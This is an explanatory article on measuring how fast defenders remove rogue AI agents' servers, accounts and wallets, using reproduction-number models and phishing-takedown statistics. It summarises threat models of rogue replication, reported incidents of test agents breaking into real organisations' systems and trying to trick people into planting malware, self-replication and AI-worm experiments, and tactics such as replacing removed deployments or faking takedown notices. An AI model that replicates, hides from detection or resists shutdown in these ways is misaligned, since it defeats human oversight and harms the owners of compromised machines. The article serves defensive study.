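# Takedown times and reappearance rates as signs of whether defenders are keeping up with rogue AI agents

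## What are rogue agents' servers, accounts and wallets, and what counts as a takedown?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, and looking at the result. Normally a person or company, the operator, decides where the agent runs and what it may do. A rogue agent acts without the authorization of its developer or operator. Specialists have worried about such agents for years, and newspapers began covering the concern in the summer of 2026, after several AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers.

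A rogue agent has to run on a machine that somebody owns and, as a rule, somebody is billed for. Once defenders (hosting companies, online platforms, AI developers, security teams, police) know about a server, they can switch it off. They can also close an account or cancel a domain name. The agent, or another copy of it, may then set up elsewhere. Security teams have long faced the same problem with phishing sites, which imitate login pages to steal passwords, and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. They have learned a fair amount by timing takedowns and reappearances. It is an open question whether the same timings would show who is gaining when defenders face AI agents.

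### What an agent needs and who can remove it

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, drew up an early list of what a rogue agent would need. Its paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defined an ability called autonomous replication and adaptation. An AI system has this ability to the extent that it can, among other things, make money on its own (through freelance work or cybercrime, for example) and buy more computing power. The definition does not require a system to steal its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, because the weights may be easy to get anyway. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

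From the defenders' side, the needs look like this:

| What the agent needs | Who can remove it | What removal leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| A rented server | The hosting or cloud company | Copies elsewhere, and the money to rent again |
| A hijacked computer | Its owner, sometimes the owner's internet provider | Every other hijacked computer |
| Paid access to a model | The model's developer or a reseller | The server, the saved files, and the option of another supplier |
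| Its own copy of the weights | Whoever controls the machine that holds the copy | All other copies |
| Accounts for email, code or selling services | The platform | Everything off that platform |
| A domain name | The registrar that sold it, or the registry above the registrar | The server behind the name |
| Money in a cryptocurrency wallet | Nobody, at the level of the payment network; an exchange can refuse to convert the coins | The keys, and whatever the agent can buy without an exchange |

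Together, these make up agent-run infrastructure. The rows are not equally important, and an agent can make up for less of one with more of another. An agent with paid access to a model can run on a small, cheap server, but it depends on a supplier who receives every request and can cut it off. An agent with its own copy of the weights doesn't need that supplier, but it needs much more powerful hardware. It is also possible to avoid both the supplier and the need to provide that hardware. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, described a prototype virus, built by academic and industry researchers, that runs its language model on the graphics processors of the computers it infects.

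Whoever holds a wallet's cryptographic keys controls its funds, with no bank or identity check involved, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level. The same paper lists services that already sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and notes that cloud services on the same terms are emerging, so an agent might pay for its computing without ever dealing with a bank. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a more limited benefit. A wallet lets software pay for things without a human approving each payment, but the people who run the servers or the model can still shut that software down. The wallet is therefore the hardest item to remove and the least useful by itself, but it matters to defenders because it pays for the next server.

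### What counts as a takedown

The unit for counting removals is a foothold, which is one item of agent-run infrastructure or one place on someone else's system that agents use. Examples include a rented server and a page on a public wiki where agents leave messages for one another. A takedown is an action by a provider, platform, developer or authority that ends an agent's use of a foothold.

Under that definition, a takedown requires both an action and an end to the agent's use. If a server goes offline because the agent stopped paying, the foothold is gone, but nobody took it down. A hosting company that promptly forwards a complaint to its customer but hears nothing back has not taken anything down. Nor has a software company that fixes the flaw an agent used to get in, if the agent is still inside.

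Suppose a rogue agent starts using a rented server on March 1. The host's abuse desk, the staff who handle complaints, discovers on March 11 that a rogue agent is using the server and suspends it on March 13. The time to discovery is ten days and the time to takedown is two. On March 14, a server paid for from the same wallet and running the same files starts up at another company. This is a reappearance, meaning a new foothold that evidence links to the same agents, and the reappearance interval is one day. Although the host acted quickly after discovering the agent, the agent had used the server for twelve days and lost only one day of work before resuming elsewhere.

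### Would shutting them down work?

In November 2024 METR published a threat model, a detailed account of how harm could occur, called rogue replication. In it, agents that nobody controls earn money, acquire computing power, copy themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. The early steps concern growth, which METR's 2023 paper had already outlined. Copies could spend their money on making more copies, running faster, improving their supporting software, and possibly training more capable successors. Even crude forms of harm could add up if enough copies took part.

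Most of the argument depends on the last step, hiding. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which cites METR on the need for emergency shutdown, says that shutting down a rogue AI system in data centers is technically fairly straightforward, but that tracking down many copies on consumer machines or across a botnet could be very difficult or effectively impossible. For the second situation, the remedies it leaves for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, which suggests that few ordinary remedies remain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also explains why switching off servers stops working against a system that can copy itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian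 government, treats rogue replication as a self-sustaining population that no single party can shut down.

Some people who take AI risk seriously find this unconvincing. They argue that such agents would have to operate at the fringes of society, fending off constant attempts to detect and remove them. Growth would make that harder, since a larger operation leaves more traces. Defenders may struggle to stop the crimes that bring in the money, but they can much more easily stop criminals' agents from spending it on large amounts of computing power, because relatively few companies sell that. Even a cloud provider that does not care about AI risk has reason to cooperate, because it cares about its reputation and its relations with other firms and the card networks that process its payments.

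Staff at a cloud company who are told that a rogue AI is running on one of their servers may doubt that they have the right to shut it down. Abuse desks know how to handle unpaid bills and hacking, but not a customer who pays on time and breaks no obvious law. It may not be illegal for an AI agent to rent a server, the name on the contract may belong to a shell company, and the staff have no easy way to check the report. Skeptics answer that a provider can usually drop a customer it does not want, and that governments would find legal grounds fast enough if they felt threatened. That seems right for an agent in a well-known company's data center. These powers do much less against an agent that keeps backups on home computers or has human helpers, because there may be no provider to contact.

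ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) includes a version of the scenario from Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology. Aguirre imagines an agent that arranges to run on an outside provider's hardware. Nobody turns it off, either because it is paying or because the people paying do not know it is there.

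The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because someone can hold both that authorities could keep rogue agents few and poor and that they could not get rid of every last one. The remaining dispute is largely about how much of the agents' computing power comes from companies that would act on a report, how fast those companies act, and how much it costs the agents to replace what they lose. Argument alone can't settle these questions, but defenders could in principle measure all three quantities.

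### Criminals' tools, strays and self-sustaining agents

Much of the public argument about "rogue AI" in 2026 grouped together events that have little in common. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's escape headlines into four kinds of failure, one of which was a controlled study. For takedowns, it is more useful to sort events by who is running the agent and on whose machines.

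Some agents work for criminals. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reported on a malicious agent that looks for language models left exposed online, hijacks them and recruits other agents into a cryptomining operation, which uses other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency. Despite the headline, this looks like a tool whose owner collects the coins. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents, and argues that this was not rogue AI either. Such agents are borderline cases because the operator authorized what they do, even if the model's developer did not. Defenders still have to deal with them, since a server looks much the same from outside whether a person or a program controls it, and criminals have good reason to want agents that come back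 after a cleanup. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which reports a replication experiment, lists keeping access to compromised systems despite repeated defensive responses as one of criminals' motives.

Other agents go rogue while running on machines that belong to their developer or tester. The best-known case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in which its model Claude had compromised real organizations' systems. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that models in its tests had tried to trick people into putting malware into an open-source project, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should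 teach us*. Some experts dislike calling these agents "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the agents did what their training rewarded and that the test environments were badly secured. He may well be right, but the definition used here depends on authorization, not motive.

Takedowns depend on where the computing happens. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes a model running without permission inside its developer's data center from one running on hardware the developer does not control. In the stray cases, whoever ran the test could stop the agents by ending the run once they noticed the activity. The footholds on other people's systems still needed cleaning up, but no agent was left to return to them.

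Agents that sustain themselves would be different, because they would buy or steal their own computing power and carry on after the original run was stopped. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) judged in October that AI agents had already broken into systems and broken out of their confines, but that full escape remained hypothetical. As of early December 2026, no clear public report contradicts that. The nearest examples in ordinary commerce are agents on a platform called iLands. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, described more than a dozen emails from them in six weeks, asking for money or paid work. One agent, Yun, wrote that every action drained its token budget (its allowance of model use) and that its paid listing had drawn no orders in 26 days. These agents are not rogue, because they run on a company's platform with its approval. Yun was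 also not close to supporting itself, though an agent willing to steal might do better.

Criminals' agents and strays exist, but self-sustaining agents have been reported only in experiments. There could be others, since agents that hid successfully would go unreported. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

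### Why look at defenders' records

A trend indicator is a quantity measured in the same way at regular intervals to show whether it is rising or falling. It can show the trend correctly even if the measurements themselves are wrong. Suppose the true number of footholds rises from 100 one year to 150 the next, and defenders find 40% of them each year. They count 40 and then 60, which is far too low but correctly shows 50% growth. A change in method can distort the trend. If defenders get better at searching and find 60% in the second year, they count 90, so the count more than doubles even though the true number rose by only 50%.

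Laboratory tests of AI models show what an agent can do in a set-up that researchers have built, usually with nobody trying to remove it, so they rarely measure how well defenders can remove one. Developers' logs come closer to real events. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the earliest, a compromise from April, came to light only after OpenAI's disclosure in the summer. But a developer's logs cover only agents that run on the developer's machines or pay for access to its models. An agent running its own copy of the weights on a rented server appears in neither the logs nor the laboratory tests. The hosting company, however, records when the rental began, when a complaint arrived and when staff suspended the server. Companies already keep these records for billing and for handling complaints, and the dates show what happened when defenders tried to remove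 the agent.

Records like these could provide three measures. Time to takedown is how long a foothold stays in use after a defender first recognizes it. The reappearance rate is how often, and how soon, the same agents set up a new foothold after a takedown. The cooperative share is the fraction of the agents' computing power that comes through providers who act on a valid abuse report within a stated time.

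## How do takedowns and returns decide whether a population grows?

When a hosting company suspends a rogue agent's server, the agent loses one foothold. Whether the total falls over time depends on how many other footholds the agent set up while that server was running and how many it sets up to replace it. A short formula combines these two numbers and shows how much a faster takedown can achieve.

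### The reproduction number

While a foothold is running, the agent can use it to get others, for example by earning the money to rent a second server or by breaking into another company's computer. Suppose each foothold produces an average of c new footholds per day. If it runs for U days before a defender discovers it, and for another D days between discovery and takedown, it produces an average of c(U + D) new footholds over its life.

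The takedown may lead to more. An agent that loses a server has a reason to rent a replacement that it would not otherwise have wanted. Let r be the average number of replacements that each takedown prompts. Then

R = c(U + D) + r

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new footholds that each foothold produces. The population grows when R is above 1, because each generation of footholds is larger than the last, and shrinks when R is below 1.

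The mathematics goes back at least to 1875, when Henry Watson and Francis Galton published a model of how family lines survive or die out. Mathematicians now call any process of this kind a branching process. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number for infectious diseases, and Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemic models to computer viruses in 1991. *Bending the Curve* (2026), which applies epidemiology to ransomware, defines this number as the additional systems that one infected system compromises when every system is vulnerable and no security controls are active. It puts WannaCry, a program that copied itself around the world in 2017, at about 2 to 3. By contrast, the R in the formula above already includes the effect of what defenders do, because U, D and r all depend on it.

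*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines a similar number for attacks that pass from one AI agent to another. It multiplies the rate of contact by the time an infected agent stays active and by the chances that a contact succeeds. Detecting an infected agent and cancelling its passwords shortens the active time, which corresponds to U + D. The formula has no term for replacement, which a count of rogue agents' footholds needs because an agent can respond to a takedown by replacing the foothold it lost.

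### A worked example

Suppose a foothold produces a new one every 20 days on average (c = 0.05), defenders take ten days to discover it and four more to remove it, and one takedown in five prompts a replacement (r = 0.2). Then R = 0.05 × 14 + 0.2 = 0.9. A hundred footholds lead to 90 new ones, those 90 lead to 81, and so on. The table compares this case with two others that have the same c and r.

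| Case | U (days) | D (days) | R | Footholds after ten generations, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 4 | 0.9 | 35 |
| Takedown twice as fast | 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 11 |
| Discovery four days later | 14 | 4 | 1.1 | 259 |

Halving the time to takedown helps more than you would expect from the small change in R. When R is below 1, a single foothold leads on average to 1/(1 − R) footholds, counting itself, before the line dies out. That is ten at R = 0.9 and five at R = 0.8.

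In the last row, agents have become better at hiding, so their footholds take longer to discover. Abuse desks still remove a foothold four days after they learn about it, so their performance figures are unchanged. But the population now grows instead of shrinking, because a day of delay before discovery does as much harm as a day of delay after it.

This is awkward because D is much easier to measure than U. The host's own records give the dates for D, but finding U requires working out when the agent first used the server, which may have looked like any other customer's before the agent was detected. Incomplete records complicate both estimates. Known values of U for ordinary break-ins also vary widely. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* quotes a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, from the security firm Mandiant, while *Bending the Curve* gives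 a historical median of around 200 days. With U at 200 and everything else as in the starting case, R would be 10.4, and no improvement in D could bring it near 1.

The formula also gives defenders a time limit. R stays below 1 only if U + D is less than (1 − r)/c, which is 16 days in the example. If discovery takes ten days, defenders have six left for the takedown. If discovery takes more than 16 days, even an instant takedown can't keep R below 1.

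That limit shrinks as r rises, and at r = 1 it disappears. In the earlier example, a host suspended the agent's server on March 13 and the agent replaced it the next day. If every takedown went that way, r would be 1 and the population could not shrink, however quickly defenders acted. To shrink it, they would have to take away whatever the agent uses to rebuild, such as its money or its backups.

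### Direction and pace

R does not measure how quickly a population grows. If R is 1.1 and replacements appear one day after a takedown, the population doubles roughly every 11 weeks. Suppose defenders then make it harder for agents to set up again, so that the reappearance interval grows to 30 days but just as many replacements eventually appear. R is still 1.1 and the population still grows, but it takes about 16 weeks to double.

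Copying speed also affects how fast the population changes. It can affect whether the population grows or shrinks too, unless defenders speed up to match. Suppose every interval in the example were a fifth as long, so that agents copied themselves five times as often and defenders found and removed footholds five times as fast. R would remain 1.1, and the doubling time would fall to just over two weeks. If only the agents sped up, c would rise to 0.25 and R to 4.7.

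Chance also matters when there are few footholds, because R is an average. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) simulated agents that each made eight attempts to start another agent, and the system approved each attempt with a fixed probability. A population "escaped" if it reached 100,000 agents. When each agent started 0.9 others on average, no population escaped. At 1.1, 21% escaped and the rest died out by chance, even though the average favored growth. But with ten separate starts, the chance that at least one escapes is about 90%.

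In the same simulation, a population can grow even when 86% of requests are refused, because eight attempts per agent still yield an average of 1.1 successes. Defenders have little time to react once growth is well above the threshold. At an average of 3, escaping populations reached 100,000 agents in a median of 11 generations, which is about four months if a generation takes 11 days, or 11 hours if it takes an hour.

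### Where the simple model fails

The formula assumes that footholds act independently, that the rates stay constant, and that agents never run out of places to go, all of which are doubtful.

**Independence.** Agents can share what they learn. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) began with a population much like the one above, in which each agent tries on its own to add others and defenders remove a fixed fraction of agents in each period. Such a population grows if additions exceed losses, whatever its size. They then let agents pool their work, so that the chance of success rises slowly with the number taking part. In their numerical example, growth requires a 20% success rate. A joint attempt by 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, so a group of that size shrinks. The rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents, and any larger population grows, even though no individual agent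 has become more capable. Ecologists call this pattern the strong Allee effect and know it from animals that survive better in groups.

If rogue agents worked like this, c would depend on how many there were, and the timing of takedowns would matter in a way that R = c(U + D) + r doesn't capture. A coordinated sweep that pushed the population below the threshold could end it, while the same number of takedowns spread over a year might not. Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory as a toy and don't claim that any current population is near such a threshold. They point out that OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks cover teams of at most 16 agents, so the public evidence doesn't show what hundreds could do together.

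They also hold the loss rate fixed, though they acknowledge that a larger population may be easier to detect. Skeptics make the same point when they argue that bigger operations leave more traces. If that's right, U falls as the population grows, which brings R back down. I expect both effects exist, but nobody has measured which is stronger.

Dependence can also help defenders, because closing one account that pays for fifty footholds may end all fifty. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists shared back-end systems and linked credentials among the ways real groups of agents break the assumptions of a branching process.

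Agents and defenders both adapt, so a value of c from last quarter may not hold this quarter. Rates also differ between footholds. If a few footholds produce most of the new ones, a provider could cut its average time to takedown by removing the unproductive majority faster, but this would barely change R, which depends mostly on how long the productive ones last.

Growth slows as rogue agents run out of new places to spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated an attack that passes between AI assistants through the files their users exchange. In larger simulations with one recent model, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, leaving fewer clean ones to infect. *AgentWorm* (2026) models agents that can be reinfected after cleanup. The infected share settles at 1 − 1/x, where x is the infection rate divided by the cleanup rate. If infection is twice as fast as cleanup, half the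 agents are infected at any time. In the paper's baseline, x is between 21 and 32, which puts the infected share above 95%.

At that level each infection leads to exactly one more, so R is 1 and the count is flat. A flat count of rogue agents' footholds could mean that defenders had caught up, or that the agents had taken nearly everything they could reach. Limits on resources can also help defenders. In the *Reachability, Not Observation* simulation, a cap on the total number of agent launches contained even a population whose average R was above 1.

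### What experiments show about copying

Two laboratory studies from 2026 measured how well agents can copy themselves onto other computers. Neither had active defenders, so they mainly provide evidence about c.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, ran more than 1,000 trials for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May. Each trial gave an agent the address of a deliberately vulnerable server and told it to break in and install a working copy of a language model, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A trial succeeded if the copy answered requests. Leaving out trials in which the model refused, the results against the same server were:

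| Model running the agent | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% |

Some models often refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 trials, so it succeeded in only 7% overall. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights and installed a copy of Qwen instead, so their results measure skill at the task rather than self-copying. That skill improved quickly, since Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of trials and Opus 4.6 came out only nine months later.

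The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. Working copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of trials at the second step and 6% at the third. Each step used servers with different weaknesses, so the decline doesn't prove that copies get worse. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the opening instruction, and the researchers then ended the run. They put each replication at 30 to 60 minutes.

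In Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly criticizes the test environment, comparing such environments to "soft jelly". He says that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very easy to notice. The Palisade paper had already argued that large model transfers are routine on machines used for AI. Both can be right, because a transfer that stands out on an accounting firm's network may look normal at a company that rents out AI hardware. U would therefore differ greatly between the two companies.

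The other study, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, came from the University of Toronto and its partners. Mogensen (2026) covered it at the start of June in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. The researchers built a worm, which is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Theirs uses a language model to work out how to attack each machine it reaches. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed a running copy of itself on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. The copies formed about five generations on average and seven at most.

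The worm took about five days to reach half the network, spreading far more slowly than the Palisade chain. It had to find its own targets and choose an attack for each, which took hundreds of calls to the language model per machine. Only 306 of its 954 attempts produced a new copy, though a machine that resisted one copy was often infected by a later one. The comparison suggests that copying the files is quick and that finding a way in takes most of the time.

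The count rose roughly linearly at first, then slowed as easy targets ran out. With independent footholds and plenty of targets, growth would have accelerated, so the simple model's assumptions did not hold even in this small network.

Evidence on r is thinner. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told agents to keep an online service running while an automated process kept removing parts of it. The only lasting solution was to set up a separate deployment that the process did not touch. Of the 21 model configurations tested, 14 never did this, and the most successful did it in 70% of runs. Many kept adding capacity where the process was removing it. Others created several new deployments when one would have been enough, which would mean an r above 1 in the formula. Most of the models were already old when the results came out, and the agents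 were following instructions, so the results show that some models can replace what they lose but not how often a rogue agent would.

An accident in the Toronto laboratory comes closer to a real takedown. In a run that Guan and colleagues excluded from their main results, a packaging mistake had given the worm the network's administrator passwords. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again. Removing almost every foothold had reduced the count but had not lowered c, as changing the passwords would have done.

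### Why laboratory values don't fit the formula

Putting these results directly into the formula gives unrealistically high values of R. An agent that made one attempt an hour with a 19% success rate would produce 4.6 copies a day. If each copy lasted 14 days, as in the starting case, R would be about 64. The Toronto worm made about 20 copies in a week with perhaps 11 running on average, or 0.26 per copy per day. With the same 14-day lifetime, its R would be nearly 4. Both calculations assume that vulnerable machines are always as easy to find as they were in the laboratory.

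Averaging over a finished run errs in the opposite direction. Every copy of the worm except the original has exactly one parent, so the number of new copies is always one less than the number of agents. A run that ends with 20.4 copies plus the original averages 20.4/21.4, or 0.95, new copies per agent. Any outbreak that starts from one agent and then stops gives a figure below 1, however fast it spread at the start.

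The set-ups differed from real conditions in ways that inflate the results. Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one planted weakness, and none ran software to detect or block attacks. The worm's language model also ran on graphics processors that the researchers supplied. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator access to a captured machine, and it managed to set up its own language model there in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

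Other features of the studies lower the figures. The Toronto team deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, and newer models may outperform those used in both studies. No single correction factor would turn a laboratory rate into a value of c for the open internet.

The largest unknown is the supply of suitable machines. The Palisade researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers that are reachable, are vulnerable and have powerful enough graphics processors, and such servers are still a small fraction of those online. That obstacle would matter less if smaller models could copy themselves. In October, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, researchers at Anthropic warned that small models might copy themselves onto internet-connected devices such as televisions and household appliances.

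## How is time to takedown measured, and what have phishing sites shown?

Time to takedown is the gap between two dates, but organizations start and stop timing at different moments, and some calculate an average before the slowest removals have happened. Researchers who time the removal of phishing sites have dealt with both problems since at least 2007. Recent averages range from about an hour to more than 11 days, and much of that spread comes from differences in when timing starts and stops.

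### Where the clock starts and stops

Suppose a rogue agent starts using a rented server on June 1. An outside security researcher identifies the agent on June 6 and reports it to the hosting company on June 8. The company's abuse desk confirms the report on June 11 and disconnects the server on June 12, but leaves the customer account open. The agent restarts the server through that account a few hours later and keeps using it until the company closes the account on June 15.

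| Clock starts | Until the server first goes offline (June 12) | Until the account closes (June 15) |
|---|---|---|
| First use (June 1) | 11 days | 14 days |
| First recognition by any defender (June 6) | 6 days | 9 days |
| Report to the hosting company (June 8) | 4 days | 7 days |
| Confirmation by the hosting company (June 11) | 1 day | 4 days |

All eight figures describe the same removal. Under the definitions used here, the time to takedown is nine days, from discovery on June 6 to the end of the agent's use on June 15, though the company could truthfully advertise a time of one day.

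Counting from first use covers the whole period when the agent could use the server to acquire more servers, but defenders often have to reconstruct that date. Counting from the report is the fairest test of the hosting company, which could not have acted earlier. Counting from confirmation leaves out the time a report spends in the queue, and a company could improve its figure just by confirming reports later.

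Moore, Clayton and Stern, in *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, measured how much a phishing site's recorded lifetime depends on when the count starts. They studied sites that appeared in one week of September 2008. Counted from the earliest report they had received, ordinary sites had a mean lifetime of 52 hours and a median of 18. They then searched a spam archive for emails advertising the same sites and moved the start back wherever an email predated the report. This raised the mean to 134 hours and the median to 30, even though the removal times were unchanged.

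Measurement can also start too early. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, found a median of 16.3 days between registration and detection for domains attackers had registered themselves, and 86 days for domains they had hijacked. But a hijacked domain's registration date is the day its legitimate owner bought it, so much of the 86 days may have passed before any attack. A hosting company would make the same mistake if it measured a hijacked server's takedown time from the start of the owner's contract.

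The end time is as hard to determine as the start time. Websites sometimes stop responding because of a fault, so automated checkers have to wait before treating a site as gone. Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, kept retrying for at least 48 hours after a temporary failure. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, stopped after three failed checks in a row, or 90 minutes, and found that 3.2% of their sites came back after that. A longer wait catches more of these returns but delays the result. The end time should be recorded as the last time the site worked, so that the wait isn't counted as running time.

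A page can also stay reachable after the phishing content has gone. PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, regularly missed removals in 2007 because hosts had replaced the fraudulent pages with generic advertising. Moore and Clayton therefore stored a fingerprint of each page and counted any significant change as a removal. This method worked because phishing pages at the time never changed, but it would fail today, since Lee and colleagues found sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times while they were running.

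Some attackers make a live phishing site look as if it has been taken down. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes phishing sites that showed suspected security scanners a notice that the domain had been suspended. A checker that accepted the notice would record a takedown while victims could still reach the site. A rogue agent could do the same to anyone scanning its server from outside, but would find it much harder to fool the company that owns the machine. This is a good reason to prefer the company's own records where they exist.

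Netcraft, a company that sells takedown services, defines two end points for measuring takedown time in *The Ultimate Guide to Domain Takedown Services in 2026* (2026). The "first outage" is when an attack becomes unavailable in any one place, and the "last outage" is when it is unavailable everywhere, including on any new host. Netcraft warns that the time to first outage can look fast while the attack is still live elsewhere. Time to last outage is a better guide to how long customers are exposed, but it depends on both how fast hosts act and how persistent the attacker is. For rogue agents it is better to measure these two things separately, so a copy on a new server is timed on its own and counted as a reappearance.

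Finally, defenders have to decide what must be gone before they count a takedown as complete. A domain name can stay registered after its page is gone, just as a rogue agent's email account can stay open after its server is shut down. Lim and colleagues counted a takedown as complete when the domain name dropped out of the registry's files, an average of 11.5 days after detection. The phishing pages that Lee and colleagues watched lasted 54 hours on average. Scam domains can last much longer. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), which studied scam text messages, found that 83.3% of the domains were still active after ten days and 65.8% after 100.

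### Footholds that are still running

Suppose defenders discover ten servers on the same day and watch them for ten days. Hosting companies remove six, two on day 1 and one each on days 2, 3, 5 and 8. The other four are still running on day 10.

The six removed servers lasted an average of 3.3 days, but that figure leaves out four servers that were still up after ten days. Statisticians call these four censored observations because their full lifetimes are unknown. Leaving them out makes removal look faster than it was, and so does counting them as removed on day 10, though to a lesser degree.

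A survival curve avoids the problem by showing the share of footholds still running at each age. The usual way to calculate one is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. On each day with a removal, you take the fraction of running servers that survived the day and multiply it by the fractions for all earlier removal days:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to day t

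For each day on which servers were removed, n is the number still running and under observation just before that day, and d is the number removed that day.

| Day | Running beforehand | Removed | Share still running afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 40% |

The curve reaches 50% on day 5, so the estimated median is five days. The four surviving servers can't change that median, however long they last, because they have all already passed it. The mean is harder to estimate, since a single server that ran for a year would raise it enormously. Defenders can instead calculate the average running time within the ten-day window. The removed servers ran for a total of 20 days and the survivors for 40, which makes 60 days across ten servers, or six days each. The true mean must be higher, because the survivors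 were still running when the window ended.

When every server is watched for the same ten days, the multiplication gives the same result as a simple count. It becomes useful when footholds enter the records at different times. Suppose one of the four survivors was discovered late and had been watched for only four days when observation ended. It counts among the running servers on days 1, 2 and 3 and then drops out of the calculation. On day 5 one server out of five is removed instead of one out of six, so the share still running falls to 60% × 4/5 = 48%. On day 8 it falls to 36%. This method uses the four days of data on the late server and requires no guess about what happened to it afterward.

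This works only if the reason for losing sight of a server is unrelated to how long it would have lasted. The assumption would fail if agents that had learned to hide from scanners also chose the hosts that were slowest to take servers down. It is also doubtful when an agent abandons a server before anyone acts. An analyst could treat that server as censored on the day the agent left, since no takedown has occurred. But if agents leave because they expect to be removed, those servers would not have lasted as long as the others, and defenders should report such departures separately.

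Survival analysis also provides the hazard, which is the chance that a foothold still in place at the start of a day will be removed that day. In the example, it is 20% on day 1 (two servers out of ten) and 12.5% on day 2 (one out of eight). The survival curve shows how many footholds are left, and the hazard shows whether defenders are still removing them. With ten servers, the hazard varies too much from day to day to be useful, but with hundreds it can reveal a hosting provider that has stopped acting.

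*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) timed phishing domains from the moment they appeared on a blocklist, which browsers and networks use to block dangerous addresses, so it missed domains that were never listed. It counted only domains that a registrar or registry had disabled within a month, because such action helped distinguish domains that attackers had bought from ones they had hijacked. The average time to takedown was about an hour, but including domains that survived the month would have raised it.

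Slow checking has the opposite effect and raises the median, because it misses sites that disappear quickly. Of the 4,084 ordinary phishing sites reported in the 2008 study, Moore and colleagues reached only 3,227. The other 21% disappeared before anyone could time them. Either kind of omission can change the median considerably. In the ten-server example, leaving out the four survivors would lower it from 5 days to 2.5 days, and missing the two servers removed on day 1 would raise it to 8 days.

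### What the early phishing data showed

Moore and Clayton's study at the University of Cambridge set the pattern for later work. For eight weeks in early 2007, they collected reports from PhishTank and checked each site twice an hour, measuring its lifetime from when PhishTank first learned of it. The 1,695 ordinary phishing sites in the study lasted a mean of 62 hours and a median of 20 hours. Hosts had removed 57% of the sites within a day of the report, but one site lasted more than 17 weeks.

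The lifetimes fitted a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms followed a bell curve. Such a distribution tends to appear when several independent factors multiply together. Moore and Clayton suggest that removal depends on several conditions, such as whether the host has dealt with phishing before and whether the bank has contacts with police in the right country. When several of these are unfavorable for the same site, it can stay up for weeks.

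A few long-lived sites therefore account for most of the total time that phishing sites were online. On the fitted curve, the slowest tenth lasted more than five and a half days and made up about 57% of that time. This matters for rogue agents because their growth depends on the mean lifetime, not the median. A host that removed typical servers twice as fast but kept ignoring the difficult ones would halve its median removal time but barely change the number of new footholds.

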